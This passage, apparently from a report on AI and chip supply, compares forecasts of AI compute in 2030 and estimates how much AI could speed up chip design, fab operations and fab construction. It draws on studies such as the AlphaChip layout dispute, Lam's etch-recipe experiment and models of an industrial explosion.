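Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks ten times more fabs could still be funded over a long period of slower growth, but only if AI created far more than $1 trillion of economic value a year. He doubts that this will happen long before AI becomes capable of taking over from humans. A rough calculation supports the scale of his estimate. Raising N3 capacity tenfold from 180,000 wafers a month would take 54 new fabs of 30,000 wafers each. At $20 billion each, they would cost about $1.1 trillion, or $220 billion a year over five years, not counting memory and packaging plants. TSMC invests about 35 percent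 of its revenue, so it would need more than $600 billion of revenue a year to pay for the fabs at that rate.

A slowdown after 2028 would still leave the world with many more chips in 2030. These totals start from about 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 and ignore chips that wear out:

| Growth in yearly sales after 2026 | Sold in 2030 | Total sold by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 1.3 billion | 2.2 billion |
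| 2.5× until 2028, then 1.56× | 0.5 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 1.7× a year | 0.3 billion | 0.65 billion |

The last row uses the growth rate that EUV machines would allow if other products kept half of the machines' time. Even at that rate, the world total slightly exceeds the 625 million implied by Epoch AI's middle estimate in 2024.

### Comparing like with like

Some forecasts describe one training run, while others describe a year's chip output or all the chips in use. The figures below are for 2030 unless the table gives another year.

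| Quantity | Forecast | Amount | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Epoch AI, 2024, limited by chips | 9 × 10²⁹ operations | Packaging and HBM allow chip output to grow 30–100% a year |
| One training run | Epoch AI, 2024, limited by power | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | American data centres grow about 15% a year |
| One training run | Bengio and colleagues | Up to 2 × 10³⁰ operations | Investment continues and one company can own 10–40% of AI chips |
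| One training run | Epoch AI, 2025 | 10²⁹ operations | Investment keeps growing |
| One training run | Nesov | About 10²⁹ operations | Spending on the largest system stops growing after 2028 |
| Yearly output | Dean | 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027 | Wafers don't run short before 2028 |
| Yearly output | Patel | 200 GW | EUV machines make only AI chips |
| Installed capacity | Dean | 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 | Wafers don't run short before 2028 |
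| Installed capacity | Epoch AI, 2025 | 130–260 million H100s' worth, Nvidia only | Growth stays at 2.3× a year |
| Installed capacity | AI Futures Project | 435 GW | Power for AI grows about 1.9× a year after 2027 |

Nesov gets his figure by extending his 2028 estimate of 5 × 10²⁸ operations by two years at 1.4-fold growth. The figure matches Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, although Nesov expects a sharp slowdown and Epoch AI expects none before 2030. They disagree mostly about the 2030s. The range for Nvidia's chips depends on whether 8-bit or 16-bit operations are counted.

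The 435 gigawatts come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which cites the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. That total includes chips made over many years, whereas Patel's 200 gigawatts are a single year's output. The growth rate in the table is calculated from Dean's estimate of 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027. At that rate, data centres would add about 200 gigawatts in 2030 alone, the most that Patel expects the world's EUV machines to support.

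## What does AI already speed up in chip design and manufacturing?

AI has made some chip design tasks many times faster, but its effect on factory output is much smaller. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that certain uses of AI raise the throughput of fab equipment by 3 to 5 percent. If every advanced fab produced 5 percent more, the extra wafers would equal the output of about two large new fabs.

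### Writing and checking designs

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a specialized code. Synopsys, a design software company, has reported that AI can make the work of producing and checking this code up to 50 times as fast, according to Zihao Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). But the figure covers only a selected part of the work. If a task takes a fraction *f* of a project and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

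*1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)*

provided the steps happen one after another. In Wang's example, writing code takes 20 percent of the project and AI makes it 20 times as fast. The project then goes only 1.23 times as fast. Even instant code writing would give no more than 1.25.

Checking a chip design takes more than 60 percent of the design cycle, according to *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design. Halving that time would make the whole cycle about 1.4 times as fast.

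*Back to the Future* (2026) tested an AI assistant on 150 questions that engineers ask while checking designs. The assistant answered 95 percent correctly, but only 85 percent of those about one kind of formal check. The test didn't measure how much time the assistant saved. The assistant used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so newer models would probably do better.

AI agents can now produce whole chip designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a team of agents that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. About five months earlier, the project's agents had designed only a fairly simple processor. Manufacturing the accelerator would take months more.

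AI could save more time by catching a mistake that would make a chip fail than by writing the design code faster. A failed chip may need new masks, which cost more than $30 million for a full N2 set, and another three to four months in the fab. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version and 75 percent ran late.

Language models can also suggest new chip architectures. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), an Nvidia researcher describes a system that generates and ranks more than 250 ideas a day. By comparison, a well-funded company seriously explores perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different designs per chip generation. In 165 trials, the system received problems from published papers with the solutions removed. It found a workable answer in 95 percent of trials and the published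 solution in 32 percent. Those matches are less impressive if the models had seen the papers in training.

Sankaralingam thinks such systems could cut architecture work from ten months or more to less than ten weeks. Better ideas could matter more for chip supply than the time saved. For example, reading prompts and writing answers on different hardware could raise throughput 1.8- to 2.5-fold, an option Sankaralingam argues the industry missed for years. A gain of that size would help AI companies about as much as doubling their number of chips, without using more wafers.

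### The dispute over Google's layout method

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange a chip's large circuit blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. They trained the system with reinforcement learning, in which it tries many layouts and receives a score for each. Google now calls the method AlphaChip.

Google has used AlphaChip to lay out blocks in several generations of its TPUs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who helped develop the method, report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that it produced 10 layouts used in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. They also describe a 2020 test in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied.

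Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023 and found no such advantage. Goldie and colleagues called the test unfair. The San Diego group then repeated it with several changes, which Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) describe in the latest version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*:

| Google's objection | Change in the new test |
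|---|---|
| The AI had no practice on other chips | The group also used Google's own pre-trained model |
| Too little computing: 26 data-collection jobs instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | 256 jobs and 8 GPUs, with more time to run |
| Training stopped too early | 400 rounds of training instead of 200 |
| The test chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre processes | The group added 7-nanometre designs |

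Human experts and an older method, simulated annealing, still did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves it. It also accepts some that make the layout worse, but fewer as the search goes on. On one 7-nanometre design, its layout needed about 0.90 metres of wiring, compared with 0.95 to 1.03 metres for AlphaChip when trained from scratch. A commercial tool already available in 2019 produced a layout that needed 0.88 metres.

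Cheng and colleagues also found that the score AlphaChip learns from, which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion, was a poor predictor of the finished design's performance among layouts that already scored well. Its rank correlation was only 0.32 with power use and less than 0.1 with timing, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Google's pre-trained model could handle one large design on which training from scratch had failed, but annealing produced a better layout for that design too.

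The two sides still disagree. Nature investigated the original paper and let it stand, publishing an addendum in September 2024. Two months later, Communications of the ACM published a critical review by the chip design researcher Igor Markov, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Communications of the ACM has since opened an investigation into the review's disclosures. It also asked Google for benchmark results and did not get them. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction as of November 2025.

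Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are adequate for real TPUs, but not that they beat the best alternatives. Both sides' results could be correct, because Google trained the model on 20 TPU blocks, so it may do better on TPUs than on unfamiliar chips. Other researchers have continued with reinforcement learning. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the score from experts' layouts instead of writing it by hand. None of these tests measured whether a chip reached production sooner.

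### Masks and simulations

Engineers distort each mask's pattern according to a set of rules, called a recipe. When a test shows an edge in the wrong place, they write another rule for similar shapes. *VPEvolve* (2026) has a language model do this work, using process manuals and feedback from a commercial correction tool. Its tests allow ten runs of the tool per case, so they measure how well the AI does with limited computing. The benchmark is derived from a free 45-nanometre design kit, so the results are weak evidence for N3.

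Engineers also simulate how manufacturing steps will affect a transistor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* reports that Nvidia's GPU software makes these simulations 20 to 100 times as fast. The speedup comes from faster calculation rather than from AI making decisions. A ten-hour simulation would take half an hour or less, but any later test on a real wafer would take as long as before.

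### Engineers against algorithms

Process development needs many such tests. To etch a hole, for example, engineers have to find a workable combination of gas flows, pressure, power and temperature. Each trial on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so they typically try only about a hundred of the trillions of possible combinations.

Researchers at Lam Research, the maker of etching machines, turned this search into a competition in 2023. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, asked engineers and algorithms to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The process was a simulation calibrated with existing data. Players submitted one or more recipes at a time and received measurements and an image of the resulting hole. The winner was whoever met the target at the lowest cost:

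*cost = $1,000 × (recipes tested + batches submitted)*

A random recipe had only a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target. Three senior engineers, each with more than seven years of experience, competed against three junior ones with less than a year. The senior engineers spent about half as much for the same progress, and the best of them met the target for $105,000. All the engineers improved quickly at first but slowed near the end, when they had to meet every requirement at once.

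The algorithms used Bayesian optimization. This method builds a statistical model from the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. The most successful algorithm picked the recipe *x* with the lowest value of

*μ(x) − κσ(x)*

where *μ* is the predicted distance from the target, *σ* is the uncertainty of that prediction and *κ* sets how much the algorithm favours unfamiliar recipes. Each of three algorithms played 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one losing attempt continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

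They then let the best engineer start the search and handed it to an algorithm at one of five points, A to E. The engineer also narrowed the range of settings to search.

| Who chose the recipes | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | 1–11% of attempts, at most, beat the engineer |
| Engineer, then algorithm from point A | 20–43% of attempts beat the engineer |
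| Engineer, then best algorithm from point C | Median cost of $52,000 |

Point C was the best time for the engineer to hand over to each of the three algorithms. Before then, the algorithms had too little information, and afterwards the engineer was spending money on trials that the algorithm could have chosen better. The best time also depends on the process and the people, and the researchers knew it only after running the whole experiment.

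The experiment measured cost but not calendar time. Engineers tested about four recipes per batch, while the algorithms tested one. For $20,000, an engineer could therefore test 16 recipes in four batches, and an algorithm could test ten recipes in ten batches. If every batch takes a day, the algorithm could save money and still finish later. The simulation also left out the variation between real wafers and machines, and covered only one of the hundreds of steps needed to make a chip.

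Lam was already using the lessons in its development work in 2023, according to *AI for IC process technology development*, a company announcement. *DANA* (2024) describes an AI agent system that uses experts' knowledge to help write etching recipes. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review, lists other systems that predict how devices and processes will behave, some of which replace slower simulations.

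Today's AI might also need less help from an engineer at the start. Kanarik and colleagues suggested that algorithms with built-in knowledge could take over from the engineer earlier. Language models can draw on much of the published science of etching, but not on the unpublished experience of a company's engineers unless the company supplies it. Near the target, where small interactions between settings matter most, any system will still need new measurements.

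### Defects, maintenance and fab planning

Inspection machines check wafers for defects between manufacturing steps, and AI can help recognize the defects and trace their causes. Finding a fault sooner saves wafers. For example, if a fab starts 30,000 wafers a month, or about 1,000 a day, and a faulty machine processes a tenth of them, detecting the problem a day earlier saves up to 100 wafers.

The overall effect on yield is uncertain. SEMI's *From Hype to Impact* (2025), a white paper from the industry's trade group, cites predictions, rather than measurements, that AI will improve yield by up to 30 percent and shorten production cycles by 20 percent. A 30 percent gain is impossible where yield is already high. If 85 percent of dies work, even a perfect process would produce only 18 percent more working dies.

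McKinsey gives estimates for several other uses:

| Use of AI | Estimated effect | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Several shop-floor tasks | 3–5% more output per machine | Throughput |
| Checks after a machine fails | 30% less downtime, or about 15 hours per failure | Machine time |
| Searching manuals and past repairs | Frees up to 20% of technicians' time | Labour |
| Reviewing process changes | Up to 20% off a 9- to 12-month review | Calendar time |
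| Planning the construction of one North American fab | Two months, or 10% | Calendar time |

McKinsey advises companies on this kind of project, so it has a reason to be optimistic, and most of the figures come without the underlying data. The throughput estimate is at least plausible. If a machine is out of use 10 percent of the time, cutting that downtime by 30 percent raises its working time from 90 to 93 percent, a gain of 3.3 percent.

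For the North American fab, software simulated different ways of scheduling workers, cranes and deliveries, and found more than 90 possible improvements. The project team also cut costs by 12 percent, probably relative to the original plan, since no one built an identical fab without the software. If a fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month opened two months earlier, it would provide about 60,000 extra wafers. Raising its output by 5 percent would provide 1,500 extra wafers a month, which would take more than three years to reach the same total.

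### Why a faster machine may not raise output

The scarcest input sets output inside a fab too, because every wafer needs every kind of machine. In this invented fab, lithography is the bottleneck:

| Change | Lithography capacity, wafers a month | Etching capacity | Deposition capacity | Fab output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 32,000 | 34,000 | 30,000 |
| Etching 5% faster | 30,000 | 33,600 | 34,000 | 30,000 |
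| Lithography 5% faster | 31,500 | 32,000 | 34,000 | 31,500 |
| Lithography 10% faster | 33,000 | 32,000 | 34,000 | 32,000 |

Because lithography is the bottleneck, speeding up etching adds nothing to output. A 10 percent improvement in lithography raises output by less than 7 percent, because etching then becomes the bottleneck. Smart Industry's *Smart manufacturing* therefore advises companies to start with the fab's constraints, which may be its bottleneck machines or the time it takes to improve yield.

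Speeding up other machines can still shorten the wait for chips. If a machine that is busy 90 percent of the time becomes 5 percent faster, it is busy about 86 percent of the time. In the queueing model used earlier for fab cycle times, wafers wait about a third less at that machine. The fab doesn't finish more wafers each month, but engineers see the results of their changes sooner, which can help them raise yield.

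Neither more wafers nor better yield will produce more AI chips if memory or packaging is the scarcer input.

### What a 5 percent gain would be worth

The world's fabs will be able to process about 1.16 million wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, up from 982,000 in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028*. This is a broader category than N3 and N2. A gain in output of 3 to 5 percent would be worth:

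| Gain | Extra wafers a month | Equivalent number of 30,000-wafer fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35,000 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 58,000 | 1.9 |

Two new leading-edge fabs would cost more than $40 billion. That is about 30 percent of the $133 billion that chipmakers worldwide will spend on equipment for 300-millimetre wafers in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Double-digit growth in global 300mm fab equipment spending for 2026 and 2027* (2026). They would also take three to five years to reach full output. Chipmakers can deploy software in existing fabs sooner, although changes to the manufacturing process still have to pass a review that normally takes nine to twelve months.

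To get the full 5 percent, however, every fab would have to improve its bottleneck machines by that much and have enough spare capacity on its other machines. The gain would also be spread across all kinds of advanced chips. TSMC's N3 lines, which produce about 180,000 wafers a month, would produce 9,000 more, less than a third of a new fab's output.

The gain also would not repeat every year without further improvements. SEMI expects advanced capacity to grow about 14 percent a year, from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. At that rate, a 5 percent gain equals about four and a half months of growth. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, a rate that adds 5 percent in less than three weeks.

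## If AI did most of the engineering, how much sooner would new capacity arrive?

AI that did most of the engineering could probably raise output at existing fabs within months and bring better chip designs into production within a year or two. It would do less to speed up new fabs. In a project that takes 36 months, halving the time for design and for qualification would save only seven months, because workers would still have to put up the building and install the machines. The evidence comes mostly from economic models, past growth rates and the judgment of engineers.

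### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories makes better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

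| Loop | Delay before AI benefits | Returns to research (*r*) | Chance that progress speeds up by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make the chips | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | Above 1 | 80% |

Forethought expects AI companies to automate software first, because they have the data and can observe their own engineers. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from senior engineers to junior ones at companies that don't develop AI, and because an AI system would often need physical experiments to test its ideas. Production would come last because it also needs robots that can do many kinds of physical work, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

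Delays in chipmaking could keep growth modest at first. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only later, as new factories open. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves so much within months that the resulting AI can shorten those delays.

### What more research could bring

In the table, *r* is the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. With an *r* of 4, doubling the effort improves chips 16-fold (2⁴). When *r* is above 1, each doubling of AI researchers produces enough progress to more than double their number again, so progress accelerates. The chances in the table leave out regulation and conflict, which could prevent this acceleration.

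In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use historical data on computing power per dollar to estimate an *r* of about 5 for all spending on chip research. They assume that human thinking accounts for 60 percent of that research, which lowers *r* to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train smarter AI, and cut it to about 4, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. The last two steps are rough judgments, but *r* would still be above 1 even if its true value were half of 4.

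80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a much smaller figure, a fivefold increase in computing power for each doubling of investment. But it also reports that investment grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2011 while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. That is about 27-fold per doubling of investment, close to the historical *r* of 5.

We can't tell from high returns how soon the improvements would arrive. Suppose all chip research so far amounts to ten years of work at today's pace. Human researchers would need another ten years to double it and improve chips 16-fold. AI that multiplied the effort by ten would, in theory, do the same research in one year. But a leading-edge wafer takes about three to four months to process, so engineers could run only three or four full experiments one after another in that year.

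*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that extra researchers may also duplicate work or struggle to split up the most valuable projects. Ten times as many AI engineers would then produce less than ten times as much progress, even if they never had to wait for wafers.

### A fab that takes 36 months

In this invented example, design and permits take 6 months, construction 14, installation of the machines 8, and qualification and ramp 8. The stages are a little shorter than at many real fabs, and a real ramp to full output usually takes longer. Installation can start only when both the cleanroom and the machines are ready:

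*completion = the later of (cleanroom ready, machines arrive) + installation + qualification and ramp*

| Case | Cleanroom ready | Machines arrive | Complete | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Month 20 | Month 20 | Month 36 | — |
| AI halves the first and last stages | Month 17 | Month 17 | Month 29 | 7 (19%) |
| Same, but machines come on the original date | Month 17 | Month 20 | Month 32 | 4 |
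| Same, but machines come four months late | Month 17 | Month 24 | Month 36 | 0 |
| AI removes the first and last stages entirely | Month 14 | Month 14 | Month 22 | 14 |
| Same, but machines come on the original date | Month 14 | Month 20 | Month 28 | 8 |

The fab would take 22 months even if design, permits, qualification and ramp took no time. If AI halved those stages but machine deliveries slipped by four months, the delay would cancel the whole saving and the fab would open no earlier than originally planned. The AI's work would still be useful, because without it the same slip would have pushed completion to month 40.

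AI could more easily halve the time spent on design than the time spent getting permits. If officials need four of the first six months to review applications, AI can shorten only the other two. Halving those two months and the last stage would save five months, or 14 percent. AI could write a better application, but it can't shorten a public comment period. Officials could also use AI to review applications faster, if the law let them.

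The example may also exaggerate how much faster design would help. Fab builders already overlap design with construction, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, so faster design saves time only where construction would otherwise have to wait for it.

Cutting the last stage from eight months to four would be hard because it would leave time for about one run of wafers through the whole process, instead of two or three in succession. Engineers would have to solve most problems before the first run, test several changes at once, or learn more from partly finished wafers. The cut would be most realistic for a fab that copies an established process.

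### Which gains would come first?

AI could increase the supply of computing power by getting more from existing fabs, improving chip designs, or helping to build fabs and tools faster. The table ranks these by how soon they could take effect. The times and the sizes of the gains are rough estimates based on the lead times and past improvements in earlier sections.

| Gain | First effect | Possible size |
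|---|---|---|
| More working chips from existing fabs | A few months to a year | Up to about 30%, once |
| More computing power per wafer from better designs | 1–2 years | Perhaps twofold or more |
| More fabs of an existing type | 2–3 years, then a ramp | No fixed limit |
| New kinds of manufacturing machines | 5 years or more | Uncertain |

Output would rise first at existing fabs because the buildings and machines are already there. If AI raised the share of working dies from 70 to 85 percent and wafer output by 5 percent, a fab would produce about 28 percent more good chips. That equals only about three months of growth at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, and a fab that already has high yields would gain less.

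Even if AI finished a better chip design instantly, the first accelerators would ship about seven months after production starts, not counting the time to make the masks, because the wafers must be processed and the chips packaged and tested. Wang calculates a hypothetical case in which AI speeds up design fourfold and checking twofold but manufacturing by only 3 percent. The time from specification to a qualified chip falls by 32 percent, so a two-year project would take about 16 months.

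But designers can improve chips without waiting for a new factory. Computing power per unit of chip area usually grows 1.35-fold a year. If AI fitted two years of that improvement into one, the yearly gain would be 1.82-fold. That is probably optimistic, because some of the progress comes from finer manufacturing processes, which need new machines and long tests.

Forethought acknowledges that some improvements in chip technology take much longer than others to reach production. A fab can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, but an improvement to an EUV machine is useful only after ASML has built the new machine and a chipmaker has installed it. Some gains therefore take as long as building a new fab, or much longer, as ASML's High-NA machines have.

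The time to build a fab also depends on how far back in the supply chain AI can help. Forethought expects faster assembly of the fab to help sooner than faster production of the machines that make parts for EUV machines.

### AI-directed workers and robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could follow their work and advise them. This could raise physical output about tenfold, a figure reached by multiplying gains of roughly twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organizations and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. A shorter online version of the paper puts the gain "within a few years".

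Leading-edge chipmaking would probably gain much less than tenfold. TSMC is already one of the best-run manufacturers, and its fabs run day and night. Construction has more room to improve, especially outside Taiwan. If AI guidance let American crews build as fast as Taiwanese ones, it would save 11 months, compared with 7 months from halving the first and last stages of the example fab.

AI guidance could also let companies build more fabs at the same time. If it doubled each worker's output, the same crews could build twice as many.

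General-purpose robots could save even more time. A robot that worked around the clock at a human pace would do 8,760 hours of work a year, so in one year about 4,000 robots could do the 35 million hours of construction a fab requires. At $100,000 each, they would cost $400 million, or 2 percent of the price of a $20 billion fab, and could then move on to the next site. The obstacle is getting robots to do skilled work, such as connecting gas pipes without contaminating the cleanroom.

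Robots would help less inside a working fab. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States, describes leading-edge fabs as already automated except for maintenance and repair. The engineer thinks even perfectly reliable humanoid robots might raise output by less than 1 percent, through fewer ruined wafers. A robot that fitted the wrong seal to a machine could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them.

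The engineer also thinks technicians won't be a lasting bottleneck because they are easy to train, with some entry-level courses taking only 8 to 10 weeks. The essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, though, suggests labour could become the most acute shortage in building data centres. TSMC's trouble finding installers in Arizona suggests labour shortages matter more for building and equipping fabs than for running them.

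### Robots that build more robots

Once robots can do all the work of making robots and factories, their number can grow without more human workers. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting rapid growth an industrial explosion. Assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour, they estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast manufacturing could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. Factories that made only more factories could therefore double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

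The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six people earning $40,000 each would earn back its price in five months. But doubling that quickly would mean building factories in weeks and recovering their cost in months instead of about ten years. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the human thinking now included in a robot's cost. The main text gives about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

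If chip factories doubled every year, they would grow about as fast as American aircraft production did in the Second World War. But we can learn little about fabs from an average for all of manufacturing, because a factory that makes steel beams can double without a supplier like Zeiss.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar doubling time with much more detailed data. He uses American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Such an economy would double about once a year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays. Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machines needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

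Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Binder shows this with a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. If capital would grow at rate *k* without delays, and new capital takes *L* years to become useful, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g = k × e^(−gL)*

| Delay | Doubling time if capital could otherwise double in 12 months | If it could otherwise double in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
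| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 9 months |
| 3 years | 29 months | 20 months |

Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time when there is no delay. With a three-year delay, similar to a new fab's, it cuts the doubling time by less than a third.

Binder thinks AI could shorten the delays themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could put up factory buildings in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Part 3 assumes that AI also makes commissioning about three times as fast and that there are no regulatory delays. If design also took no time and installation sped up as much as commissioning, the example fab would take about 8 to 11 months.

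But Binder's model leaves out the time buyers wait while suppliers fill earlier orders. He argues that a backlog reflects the length of the queue, not the time needed to build a machine. This is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its toolmaking capacity, but the next fabs will have to wait for ASML's machines.

One reader of Part 1 argued that leading-edge chips could be the main bottleneck because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by starting more production, though he said he hadn't examined chips in detail. Another reader suggested that companies could expand production of older types of chips much faster than they could expand EUV lithography.

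### An engineer's lower estimate

The Samsung engineer expects AI to make a much smaller difference. Assuming AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, the engineer estimates that leading-edge capacity would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year instead of 14 percent. If that growth lasted, capacity would double 10 to 14 months sooner, in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

The limits on speed are mostly physical. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment has to run for weeks or months before its faults appear. A change at step 50 of the process may cause a defect at step 350. Other defects appear only when a fab is processing perhaps 1,000 wafers a day, so engineers can't find them by testing a few wafers. AI can analyse the results faster, but engineers still have to make the wafers first.

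The engineer calls the estimate a guess, and it covers only the next two to three years. Few fabs started after such AI appeared could open in that time, so the effect would probably be small even if AI later made a large difference. The post also lists evidence that would change the engineer's mind, such as simulations that predict yield without real wafers, or ASML making more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years, almost twice the number it is considering for 2028.

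Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle, but AI could help record it. For example, cameras and sensors might capture techniques that a mirror maker at Zeiss uses but no manual describes. Zeiss would have to agree to share these techniques with an AI system, and a new worker or robot would still need practice. The best mirror makers might also have less time to make mirrors while they taught the AI.

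Economists describe a more general version of the same problem. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that tasks that remain slow, or "weak links", hold back the growth that automation could otherwise bring. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* replies that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome this constraint, but that growth might still take decades to speed up noticeably.

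Binder is more optimistic. He says that if humans still had to do one task in 20, people freed from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. That is true over a long enough period, but a former accountant can't replace an experienced mirror maker next month, so scarce skills could still limit growth in the first few years.

### What if speed became worth almost any price?

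The lower estimate assumes that chipmakers keep working much as they do now. If AI became as productive as a skilled worker, chipmakers would have reason to attempt far more. 80,000 Hours suggests that a chip costing about $2 an hour to run could then earn $20 to $200 an hour, and that investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips.

A foundry would then worry less about building too much capacity. In the earlier example of a foundry deciding how much to build, it would build 145 units instead of 100 if each unit that customers needed earned 800 a year rather than 80.

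Higher prices could also fund suppliers' expansion. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that if large cloud companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of gas turbines, the extra money would cover about 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending. An EUV machine costs roughly $340 million, by Patel's figures. If chipmakers paid double for the 85 machines ASML plans to make in 2027, ASML and its suppliers would have about $29 billion more to spend on factories, training and spare capacity. Little of that spending would produce more machines the same year.

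Companies could also spend more on experiments to finish them sooner. Suppose engineers want to test four changes to a process, and each run takes three months. Testing them one after another takes a year. Testing all 16 combinations at once takes three months and also shows how the changes affect one another, but it needs 16 batches of wafers instead of four. Most engineering teams would struggle to analyse so many results for every problem, whereas AI could do it cheaply. The extra batches would take machine time away from customers' chips, so this would make most sense when a better process promised a large gain.

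A chipmaker that expected such high returns might also build empty cleanrooms before it had orders, and buy spare machines in case others arrived late. In the 36-month example, a finished cleanroom would remove the first 20 months. If the machines were ready too, the fab would be complete in 16 months, or 12 if AI also halved the last stage. This would save much more time than using AI to speed up the paperwork, but the chipmaker would have to start spending before the AI boom arrived.
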